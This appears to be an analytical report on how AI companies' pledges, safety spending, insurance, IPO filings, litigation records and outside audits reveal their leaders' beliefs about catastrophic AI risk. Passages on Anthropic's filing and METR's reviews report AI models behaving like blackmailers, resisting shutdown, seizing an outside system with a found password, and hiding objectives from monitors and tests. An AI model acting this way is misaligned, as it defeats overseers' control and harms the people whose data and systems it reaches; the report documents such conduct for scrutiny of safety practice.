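Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Public shareholders might push a company to move faster, so a worried chief executive could have reason to wait. The delay would be a costly signal if OpenAI badly needed the money. But Basu noted that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It could raise that by selling about 2% of its equity, so the delay wouldn't force it to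 choose between safety and funding.

虎嗅网 had suggested that Altman needed a respectable excuse for the delay because OpenAI was losing money. The private fundraising weakens the idea that investors had lost interest, but a private sale would also spare OpenAI much of the scrutiny that comes with a public one. The delay is therefore weak evidence of worry. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI also turned down money or slowed its spending.

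### Evaluators, new models and a second essay

Anthropic kept the promise it could carry out alone, at least at first. Amodei reported in his November essay that the company had started working with embedded evaluators. This is modest evidence that its directors take the danger seriously, because a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen the safer option of the accord, which let it pick an auditor and keep the findings private. The evidence will be stronger if the evaluators stay after reporting something Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause also seemed to require a sacrifice, but the company withdrew it before having to make one.

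Meanwhile, the companies continued to release models. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June and had Claude Fable 5.2 by early December, when the security startup Gray Swan listed it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Amodei had said that pacing would not stop progress, but critics can reasonably ask what the companies have slowed. Because nobody had stated a planned rate of progress beforehand, an outsider can't tell from these releases whether a company is pacing itself, or whether the models would have appeared sooner or been more capable without the September calls.

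Amodei's second essay is more specific about what he wants from lawmakers, listing five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles and hoped to "formalize" them over time. Until it does, Anthropic can drop these steps more easily than it could drop a formal commitment.

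Amodei asked again two months later, for more and in greater detail, which counts slightly in his favor. USCAP's departing members lost interest in a climate law once it looked unlikely to pass, whereas Amodei kept asking for an AI law that the president opposed. A worried leader might persist like this, but so might one who thinks the law would favor Anthropic and expects a friendlier government later.

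In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise sounds sincere but, like DuPont's 1975 pledge, it lets the company decide when the condition is met. It does clarify his stated view that the danger is serious but careful companies can make it very small. Someone who believes that can run an AI company without hypocrisy, and observers who assume he privately expects disaster are probably reading too much into his warnings.

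### A ceiling and a way to measure it

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Like Amodei's limits on speed, the proposal does not bind OpenAI until its rivals agree.

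Brockman had also helped fund Leading the Future, the political network that favors lighter regulation. The two positions are compatible if he would rather have an agreement among companies than a law. His proposal and donations are much better evidence of who he thinks should make the rules than of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

The proposed measure was perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. A limit could forbid companies from going below a set perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. This would cap capability, so it would suit a trailing company better than Amodei's speed limit would. But outsiders can't see the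 companies' unreleased models, so they can't be sure which company is ahead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the measure would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

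A company that wants no limit can always find fault with the proposed measure, as some companies did with California's safety bill. Kaplan's reply looks more constructive because he gave competitors information he could have kept private, though he may also have been defending Anthropic's position in the race. The companies would reveal more about their beliefs if they agreed on a numerical limit and the consequences of exceeding it, since the limit could then stop one of them from building a model it wanted.

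### Whether agreement among rivals helps

Although the four leaders who agreed on 12 September compete for the same customers and researchers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between parties with opposed interests would be. Their companies face the same regulators, lawsuits and nervous investors, and so have similar interests in how dangerous AI looks. The companies differ more over who should slow down and by how much. The September endorsements left that open, so each leader could support the general idea while imagining a version that suited his own company.

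Zuckerberg's opposition makes the endorsements slightly more informative because it shows that an executive could refuse. If a third of unworried executives would have refused and no worried ones would have, an endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.67, or about 1.5, and would raise an observer's confidence that the endorser was worried from 50% to 60%. But one refusal is too little evidence to estimate the share of unworried executives who would have refused. Meta had also long tended to play down the dangers of AI in public, so refusing was probably easier for Zuckerberg than for Altman.

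All the leaders had also watched the same incidents, so if they misread the Hugging Face hack, they may all have misread it the same way.

### Employees' signatures and executives'

Some company leaders signed the July statement, which many people treat as a message from workers to their bosses. Besides Amodei, the signers include Pachocki and Kaplan, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. These people help decide what their companies build, so their signatures are better evidence of what the firms believe than those of even a large number of engineers.

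Ordinary employees have less to gain from looking worried, because a research engineer doesn't need to impress regulators. But how much a signature reveals depends on the workplace. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, some employees might sign to fit in. Suppose 80% of worried employees and 50% of unworried ones would sign there, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. At a company whose management dislikes the idea, suppose 30% and 5% would, a ratio of 6. On these invented figures, each of the 62 signatures from Meta employees is stronger evidence that the signer is worried than each of the 533 from Anthropic employees. The Meta signatures are still poor evidence of what the company believes, because Zuckerberg runs it and disagreed.

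Employees' comments can be more useful than their signatures, although only 76 of the 1,171 signers left a comment. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and has spent three years testing what AI can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock". Micah Carroll, who prepares for misaligned AI at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up. People in these jobs often see results before the public does, so their comments are useful evidence about the danger itself. The comments also give some idea of what the employees' directors have probably heard, but they can't show whether the directors believed it. OpenAI's executives had reportedly heard warnings from their staff months before the hacking, and went ahead.

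Coxon gave up far more by resigning than by signing a statement, but his resignation is mostly evidence of his own belief. He and Amodei had signed the same request in July, and by mid-September Coxon had left Anthropic over the danger while Amodei was still running it. They may have disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, or only about whether Anthropic was making one less likely, and the request they both signed doesn't show which.

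## What AI companies spend on safety, computing and insurance

In July 2023, the same month that OpenAI and six other companies made their promises to the White House, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. A chip that is running safety experiments can't also train the next product, so keeping this promise would have left OpenAI with less compute for its products.

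### OpenAI's 20%

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had secured 100 units by then and used 1,500 units over the next four years, the promised 20 units would be only 1.3% of the total. This limit was easy to miss, and a letter to OpenAI from Senator Schatz's office (2024) described the promise as 20% of the company's computing resources. Still, it was a lot for a research group at the time. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

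The announcement also gave no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Different readings of the figure would have given the team very different amounts of computing power.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
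| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

OpenAI closed the team after about ten months. Six people told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI could still have been keeping its promise, because at 5% a year the team should have had only about 4 units by then, or less than one if most of the computing was saved for the last year. The team got a share of the regular quarterly budget and could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned those requests down, which is stronger evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. OODA Loop carried a similar account from someone on the team, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

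Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a team tend to think it deserves more resources. But these sources feared losing their jobs or shares for talking. Leike also made the same complaint under his own name after he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said the company's safety work would rely heavily on testing the models it was building.

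When the senators asked whether it would honor the promise, OpenAI said it would, according to NDTV. Altman posted on 1 August 2024 that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI set the computing aside for controlling superintelligent AI, and described work on the safety of current models, including misuse and bias, as additional. If it counts that work too, it could reach 20% without doing anything more about controlling superintelligent AI. The four years don't end until July 2027, so the company could still keep its promise, but outsiders would need its internal records to check.

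Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. The company reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on their team, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of the company's broader research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more favorable than most commentators, though he thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Safety researchers may have more influence on the people training the models if they work beside them than if they work on a separate team. But a separate team has its own budget, so its leaders can at least notice and complain when the company cuts it.

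OpenAI's announcement had warned that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. Executives who believed this and thought the team could help prevent extinction would probably have protected its supply of chips. The refusals make it less likely that OpenAI's leaders believed both things. They may have feared extinction but doubted the team's approach, since Altman and Brockman said they preferred testing to theory. Company politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever left, the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its computing. One source objected that the shortages had started before the vote.

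### What outsiders can count

The refusals at OpenAI became known only because insiders talked about them. Without such disclosures, outsiders have to rely on less direct measures of how much a company spends on safety.

| Measure | How outsiders can get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Job titles, or numbers from current and former employees | A title doesn't show what someone works on |
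| Share of published research | Counting a company's papers by subject | Companies keep much of their other research secret, which makes the safety share look larger |
| Grants to outside researchers | Company announcements | They also buy goodwill, and cost little compared with the whole budget |
| Computing for safety | Disclosures or leaks | Companies decide what counts as safety |
| All computing | Filings for share offerings and company accounts | It covers serving customers as well as building new models |

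Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of future, human-level AI had left. The company's leaders might have let the group shrink because they thought the danger was small, or staff might have left because they thought the danger was large and no longer trusted the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the safety researchers who resigned, gave the second reason. The departures are therefore better evidence of a disagreement inside OpenAI than of what its leaders believed.

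Outsiders have much better information about total spending on computing, because a company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about its large commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took that figure from Anthropic's October 2026 filing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing and put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two presumably counted different things, so even a documented total depends on what the writer includes.

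Almost any safety budget looks tiny next to these totals. Employing 500 safety researchers for ten years, at $1 million each per year, would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of $567 billion. That group would be 20 times the size of the team OpenAI closed.

It may seem that directors who really expected a disaster would not put hundreds of billions of dollars into causing it. But suppose $100 billion of computing brings in $130 billion if nothing goes badly wrong and nothing if there is a catastrophe. The investment makes money as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 23%, because

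1 − 100 / 130 ≈ 0.23

When an oil company raised a platform, it showed only that it wasn't nearly certain the sea level would stay the same. Building a data center shows even less about what a company believes, because it rules out only a fairly high expectation of disaster. Directors who cared only about profit would build one whether they put the chance of disaster at 1% or 20%, and in a race with other companies they might build it even if they thought the chance was higher.

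The terms of the contracts would be more informative than their size. A company that thought it might have to stop building new models would pay extra for the right to cancel its orders. Without that right, it would still owe the money during a pause, though it could use some of the chips to serve existing customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, far less than either total for its computing, so it is relying on years of further growth or fundraising. Contracts on that scale make slowing down more expensive, even if a company's directors later become more worried.

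### Why the same share can mean different things

Even an exact figure for safety spending would be hard to interpret. Some safety research, such as designing a test or studying the inner workings of a small model, needs little computing. OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted more computing because it planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to expand the work. A company that gives safety 1% of its computing may not care about the danger, or its researchers may have run out of useful experiments.

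Much safety work also makes products better. OpenAI's announcement mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. Companies use it to make models follow human intentions, and it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, so companies might differ on whether to count all of its cost as safety spending or none of it.

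Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year, and each reports that 5% of it goes on safety.

| Yearly spending | Unworried company | Worried company |
|---|---|---|
| Making current products reliable | $700 million | $400 million |
| Avoiding lawsuits and obeying regulations | $300 million | $100 million |
| Research on controlling future models | $0 | $500 million |
| Total | $1 billion (5%) | $1 billion (5%) |

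The unworried company sells mainly to banks and hospitals, which insist on reliable products, so it would spend its $1 billion even if its directors thought a catastrophe was impossible. The worried company has less demanding customers and spends half its safety budget on something they didn't ask for.

Now suppose each company discovers in a private test that its newest model can hide its plans from the software that monitors it, and customers and regulators don't know. The worried company doubles its research spending on future models to $1 billion, which raises its safety share to 7.5%. The unworried company changes nothing. But if a new law added $500 million to the unworried company's legal costs, its share would also rise to 7.5%. An observer could tell the two companies apart only by seeing an increase in the research that neither attracts customers nor satisfies a law.

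Such an increase would be especially informative while chips were scarce, because the research would then delay a product. OpenAI's executives faced that kind of choice when they refused the Superalignment team's requests. But a worried company might not increase its research if it can't find enough capable people to do it. A company may also tell investors something about this spending that doesn't match its plans. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down in its filing how much it would sacrifice for safety, which a company might do to reassure shareholders.

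### Insurers back away

Insurers must price a risk or refuse to cover it, and they lose money if they misjudge it. They have become more cautious about AI since 2025. That year the insurer Berkley introduced what National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes as the first "absolute" AI exclusion, for several specialized kinds of liability policy. It was written to block claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* recounts a November 2025 Financial Times report that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims.

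In January 2026 an organization that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced a generative AI exclusion for general business liability, according to Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, so how many businesses lose cover will become clear only as they renew their policies.

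CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites an assessment that generative AI fails three standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Insurers don't know how large or how frequent losses could be, and they can't see how customers use AI. One model's failure could also hit thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer will pay about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses depend on the same model, and it has a 1% chance a year of failing and costing each of them $1 million, the insurer will usually pay nothing but will occasionally owe $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year either way, but reliance on a shared model could bankrupt the insurer.

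An insurer may therefore refuse AI risks without thinking that losses are likely. The exclusions also mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, and the lawsuits that prompted them involve ordinary harms. AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and similar personal harms 10.2%. The exclusions are good evidence that insurers expect more lawsuits and can't predict the cost. Because extinction would leave no one to file claims, the exclusions aren't evidence of how likely insurers think it is.

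Insurers will still cover AI when they can examine what they are covering. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. But according to CSIS, such specialized policies have limits of $25–50 million per customer, which would be of little use to a large AI company.

### The cover that AI companies have

OpenAI bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks with help from the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Insurance Journal (2025). Another source told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the company's possible losses. The maximum of $300 million is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Aon's head of cyber risk said that insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies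 that build AI models, according to PYMNTS.

The AI companies have therefore considered using their own money. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering self-insurance that would draw on the roughly $60 billion it had raised, and that Anthropic was already using its own funds toward the settlement. OpenAI also discussed setting up a "captive", an insurer that a business owns to cover itself.

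These figures show what the companies expected from the courts. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) lists copyright suits against OpenAI by authors and The New York Times, and a suit against it by the family of a teenager who died by suicide. A company facing these claims would want insurance even if its directors thought superhuman AI was impossible. So OpenAI's insurance is strong evidence that it feared large legal bills, but almost no evidence of what it believed about catastrophe.

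Setting money aside is also weaker evidence of worry than buying insurance, because even a large reserve can cost a company little. A company that pays a $30 million premium never gets it back. If it puts $300 million into its own captive insurer and nobody makes a claim, it keeps the money and loses only the extra return it could have earned by investing elsewhere, perhaps $15 million a year.

Anthropic came closer to addressing catastrophe in its filing, where it warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, like the one Dario Amodei described in September, might well be such an incident. But the company gave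 no probability, and OpenAI's experience shows that AI losses far too small to threaten humanity can exceed the available cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing also covers more routine problems, such as rising costs for insuring the company's directors and "uncapped indemnities", which are promises to cover other people's losses without an upper limit.

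Even directors who expect a catastrophe have little financial reason to insure against all the damage. If a company with $200 billion in assets caused $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most $200 billion, so insurance for the other $800 billion would benefit only the victims. The lack of such insurance therefore doesn't show that directors are unworried. If a company bought it anyway, or supported a law requiring it to, that would be much better evidence that its directors were worried.

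CSIS proposes that the federal government help cover catastrophic AI losses, as it does for nuclear accidents. An AI company's support for this plan would be hard to interpret, since any company would like taxpayers to bear some of its losses. Its support would reveal more if it also offered to pay into the fund according to how dangerous its own models were, because those payments would be low only for a company that could show its models were safe.

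## What AI companies tell investors, courts and outside inspectors

An AI company that misstates its views in a joint letter risks little more than embarrassment. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus (the document that describes a share offering to buyers), courts can punish witnesses who lie under oath, and outside inspectors who have seen a company's internal data can contradict it in public. Anthropic faced both investors and inspectors in the autumn of 2026. By then, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had exposed some of its founders' private messages.

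### Liability for a prospectus

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its draft prospectus, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. The SEC doesn't vouch for the accuracy of these documents, so companies' honesty depends largely on the threat of lawsuits. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue to recover losses if the final version contains a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor. They can also sue if it omits important information that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The chief executive, finance chief and most of the directors must sign the registration statement, and they can be liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care.

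The people who direct a firm therefore approve its prospectus, but they mostly did not approve the Business Roundtable's statement. The law also covers statements of belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sentence beginning "we believe" can be false if the speaker doesn't hold the belief, and can mislead if it omits facts that undermine the belief. Investors could have sued the cigarette makers over their 1954 declaration that smoking was harmless if it had appeared in a modern prospectus.

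A company can avoid that danger by not stating a belief. Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by" outsiders that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). That sentence would be true even if only one junior employee at Anthropic had raised the concern. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays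 down the danger. The unsworn remarks of Anthropic's leaders are better evidence of how likely they think extinction is than the sentence in the filing, which carries legal liability.

The filing is more useful on events that have already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed behavior resembling blackmail in AI models, including its own, and attempts to resist shutdown. Anthropic also described a security test in which one of its models found a password, used it to take control of an outside system and read someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Federal appeals judges have ruled in cases against Alphabet and Facebook that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic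 therefore had a legal reason to disclose the incidents, whatever its directors thought they meant.

Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to detect problems. Its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and the company warned that misaligned models could undermine that work. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result", Nolan reports. Directors who signed these warnings can't easily claim later that they fully trusted the tests.

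Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the company as saying that its business plan depends on AI improving itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These passages fit Amodei's public account of a race. They are good evidence that the directors see a conflict between safety and sales, but they don't show how often the directors would choose safety.

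### Why companies list every danger

The law that discourages omissions also makes warnings cheap. Suppose a company is selling $50 billion of shares, and one more warning would lower the price by 0.01%, or $5 million. If it leaves the warning out and the danger materializes, buyers could recover $20 billion. The warning pays for itself if the chance of the danger is above

$5 million / $20 billion = 0.025%

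or one in 4,000. Directors who put the chance at 1% and directors who put it at 50% would both include it.

The risk of lawsuits is a weaker reason to mention extinction, since no investors would survive to sue. But investors could lose money if people just became more afraid of AI, and might argue that the company had hidden its staff's fears. Anthropic's employees had expressed those fears so publicly that omitting them would have looked odd.

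The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor measure of how worried it is. The risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to 69,800 words, while Mills gives 15,600 for those in Meta's IPO filing. But the risk factors for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, run to 50,400 words, and few people think quantum computers threaten human survival.

Research on the risk factor sections of company filings suggests looking at their details. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it, so these sections aren't all padding. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that investors reacted more strongly to warnings that gave specifics such as names, places and amounts. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that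 when companies changed the wording of their regular reports, their shares tended to do worse afterward, especially if the changes were in the risk factors. These studies cover ordinary business dangers, which happen often enough to check. Nobody can test warnings about extinction that way, but an observer can still look for specific claims and changes in wording.

The annual reports of other AI companies show how little standard wording reveals.

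| Company | Dangers of its own AI listed in its annual report for 2024 | What its leaders had said about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, privacy, security | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 warning |
| Microsoft | Flawed training, biased data, offensive or illegal output | Two senior technologists signed; the chief executive said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI |
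| Meta | Harmful content, deepfakes, bias, security | Its leaders did not sign |

Alphabet's and Meta's lists of risk factors are nearly the same. If the lists followed leaders' beliefs, Alphabet's should look more alarming. AI is only part of what the companies sell, and they have much else to warn about. They also face less legal pressure over annual reports, because investors who sue over a report usually have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them.

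Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in an offering. That makes the warning more informative than the usual boilerplate, since the company could have copied milder wording. But the warning is still written for investors worried about their money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. It would reveal more about the directors' views if they had to include their own estimates of the harm to outsiders.

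### Private messages in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, alleging that its leaders had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Both sides published old emails, and lawyers questioned several founders under oath. A few messages give some evidence of what the founders thought about the danger of AI.

| Date | Writer and reader | Content | Other reason to write it |
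|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2015 | Sam Altman to Musk | People almost certainly can't stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first; safety should be a "first-class requirement" | He wanted Musk's support, and Musk was known to fear AI |
| January 2016 | Ilya Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman | OpenAI should share less as it gets closer to building AI, since open research could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system | Secrecy also protects a lead over rivals |
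| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever to Musk and Altman | Musk's terms could give him absolute control, and they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" | They were fighting over who would run the company |
| 2017 | Brockman to himself, in a journal | How he might reach $1 billion, and whether it would be wrong to cut Musk out | None, since he had no reader |

Altman's private emails to Musk match what he wrote publicly that year, which is some evidence that he didn't invent his fears for the press. But Musk was a possible donor who already had those fears, so a founder who wanted his money might have written the same emails without being worried. Musk alleges in his complaint that Altman took advantage of his concern about AI. The emails also show the race argument in its earliest form, years before OpenAI had a product to defend.

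Sutskever's email is better evidence of worry. He was arguing with colleagues about a practical decision, and he described a specific way openness could lead to disaster. He was also weighing OpenAI's interests, since he wrote in the same message that sharing research was still useful for recruiting in the short run. Brockman's journal is the most candid of these documents, but the entries that became famous are about money and control. They show that in 2017 he was thinking about getting rich, but he could also have believed that AI might kill people.

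Testimony has added less. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever discussed a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before they fired Altman in 2023. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He acknowledged in the deposition that much of the material had come from one other executive, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked all of it with the people involved. An oath discourages a witness from inventing things, but it doesn't verify what he heard from others. The memo was also more about Altman's honesty than the odds of a catastrophe.

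The parties also chose what the public saw. Musk's lawyers highlighted journal entries that made Brockman look greedy, and OpenAI replied by publishing more of the surrounding text and accusing Musk of picking out fragments. This record is better evidence than the tobacco archives in one way, because two well-funded opponents with different interests searched the same files. But they were fighting about a charity's promises, so neither side needed to prove how likely the founders thought extinction was, and messages on that subject may still be unpublished. The published messages are also around ten years old and show little about what the same people believed once their models could do serious harm.

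### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside inspectors can ask companies about their current models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

| METR's review | What it could see | Verdict on the risk | Verdict on Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on AI automating research | The February report and some private material | Very low, as Anthropic said | The evidence was inadequate |
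| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Probably low, as Anthropic said | "Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| November 2026, on AI automating research | The private report, 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews | Low, as Anthropic said | The models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research in question. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a no.

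Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three kinds of catastrophe and raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. Its listed limitations include the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities, and notice tests more often, than the company believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

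METR's criticism doesn't show that Anthropic's directors privately think the risk is high, because a company can believe its models are safe enough today without being able to prove it. The criticism does give a reason to expect more worry about later models, because limited capability is one of the current protections and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

The November review lets readers compare a company's public and private accounts of the same thing, a comparison that took historians decades in the tobacco and oil cases. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible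 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a 1.97-times acceleration from one of the private indicators.

The missing sentence mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from mid-July might plausibly have crossed it already. The Global Climate Coalition's edited primer misled readers through a similar omission, but Anthropic's was smaller, and the company showed the full text to outsiders who were free to criticize it. The omission also concerns the speed of research, so it reveals little about how likely the directors think a disaster is.

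Both known slips, the miscounted survey answer and the missing sentence, made things look safer. If such slips were equally likely to go either way, both would do so by chance a quarter of the time. Reviewers of a safety argument also look harder for errors that make it seem stronger than it is. The pattern is a reason to keep watching for more slips, but it isn't good evidence of a deliberate slant.

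METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but this estimate is uncertain. By Brinsa's account, the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which shows that how productive people feel can differ greatly from how fast their company improves its models.

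Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A company would want to keep such information secret whether it feared a race or wanted to win one. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave both reasons and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

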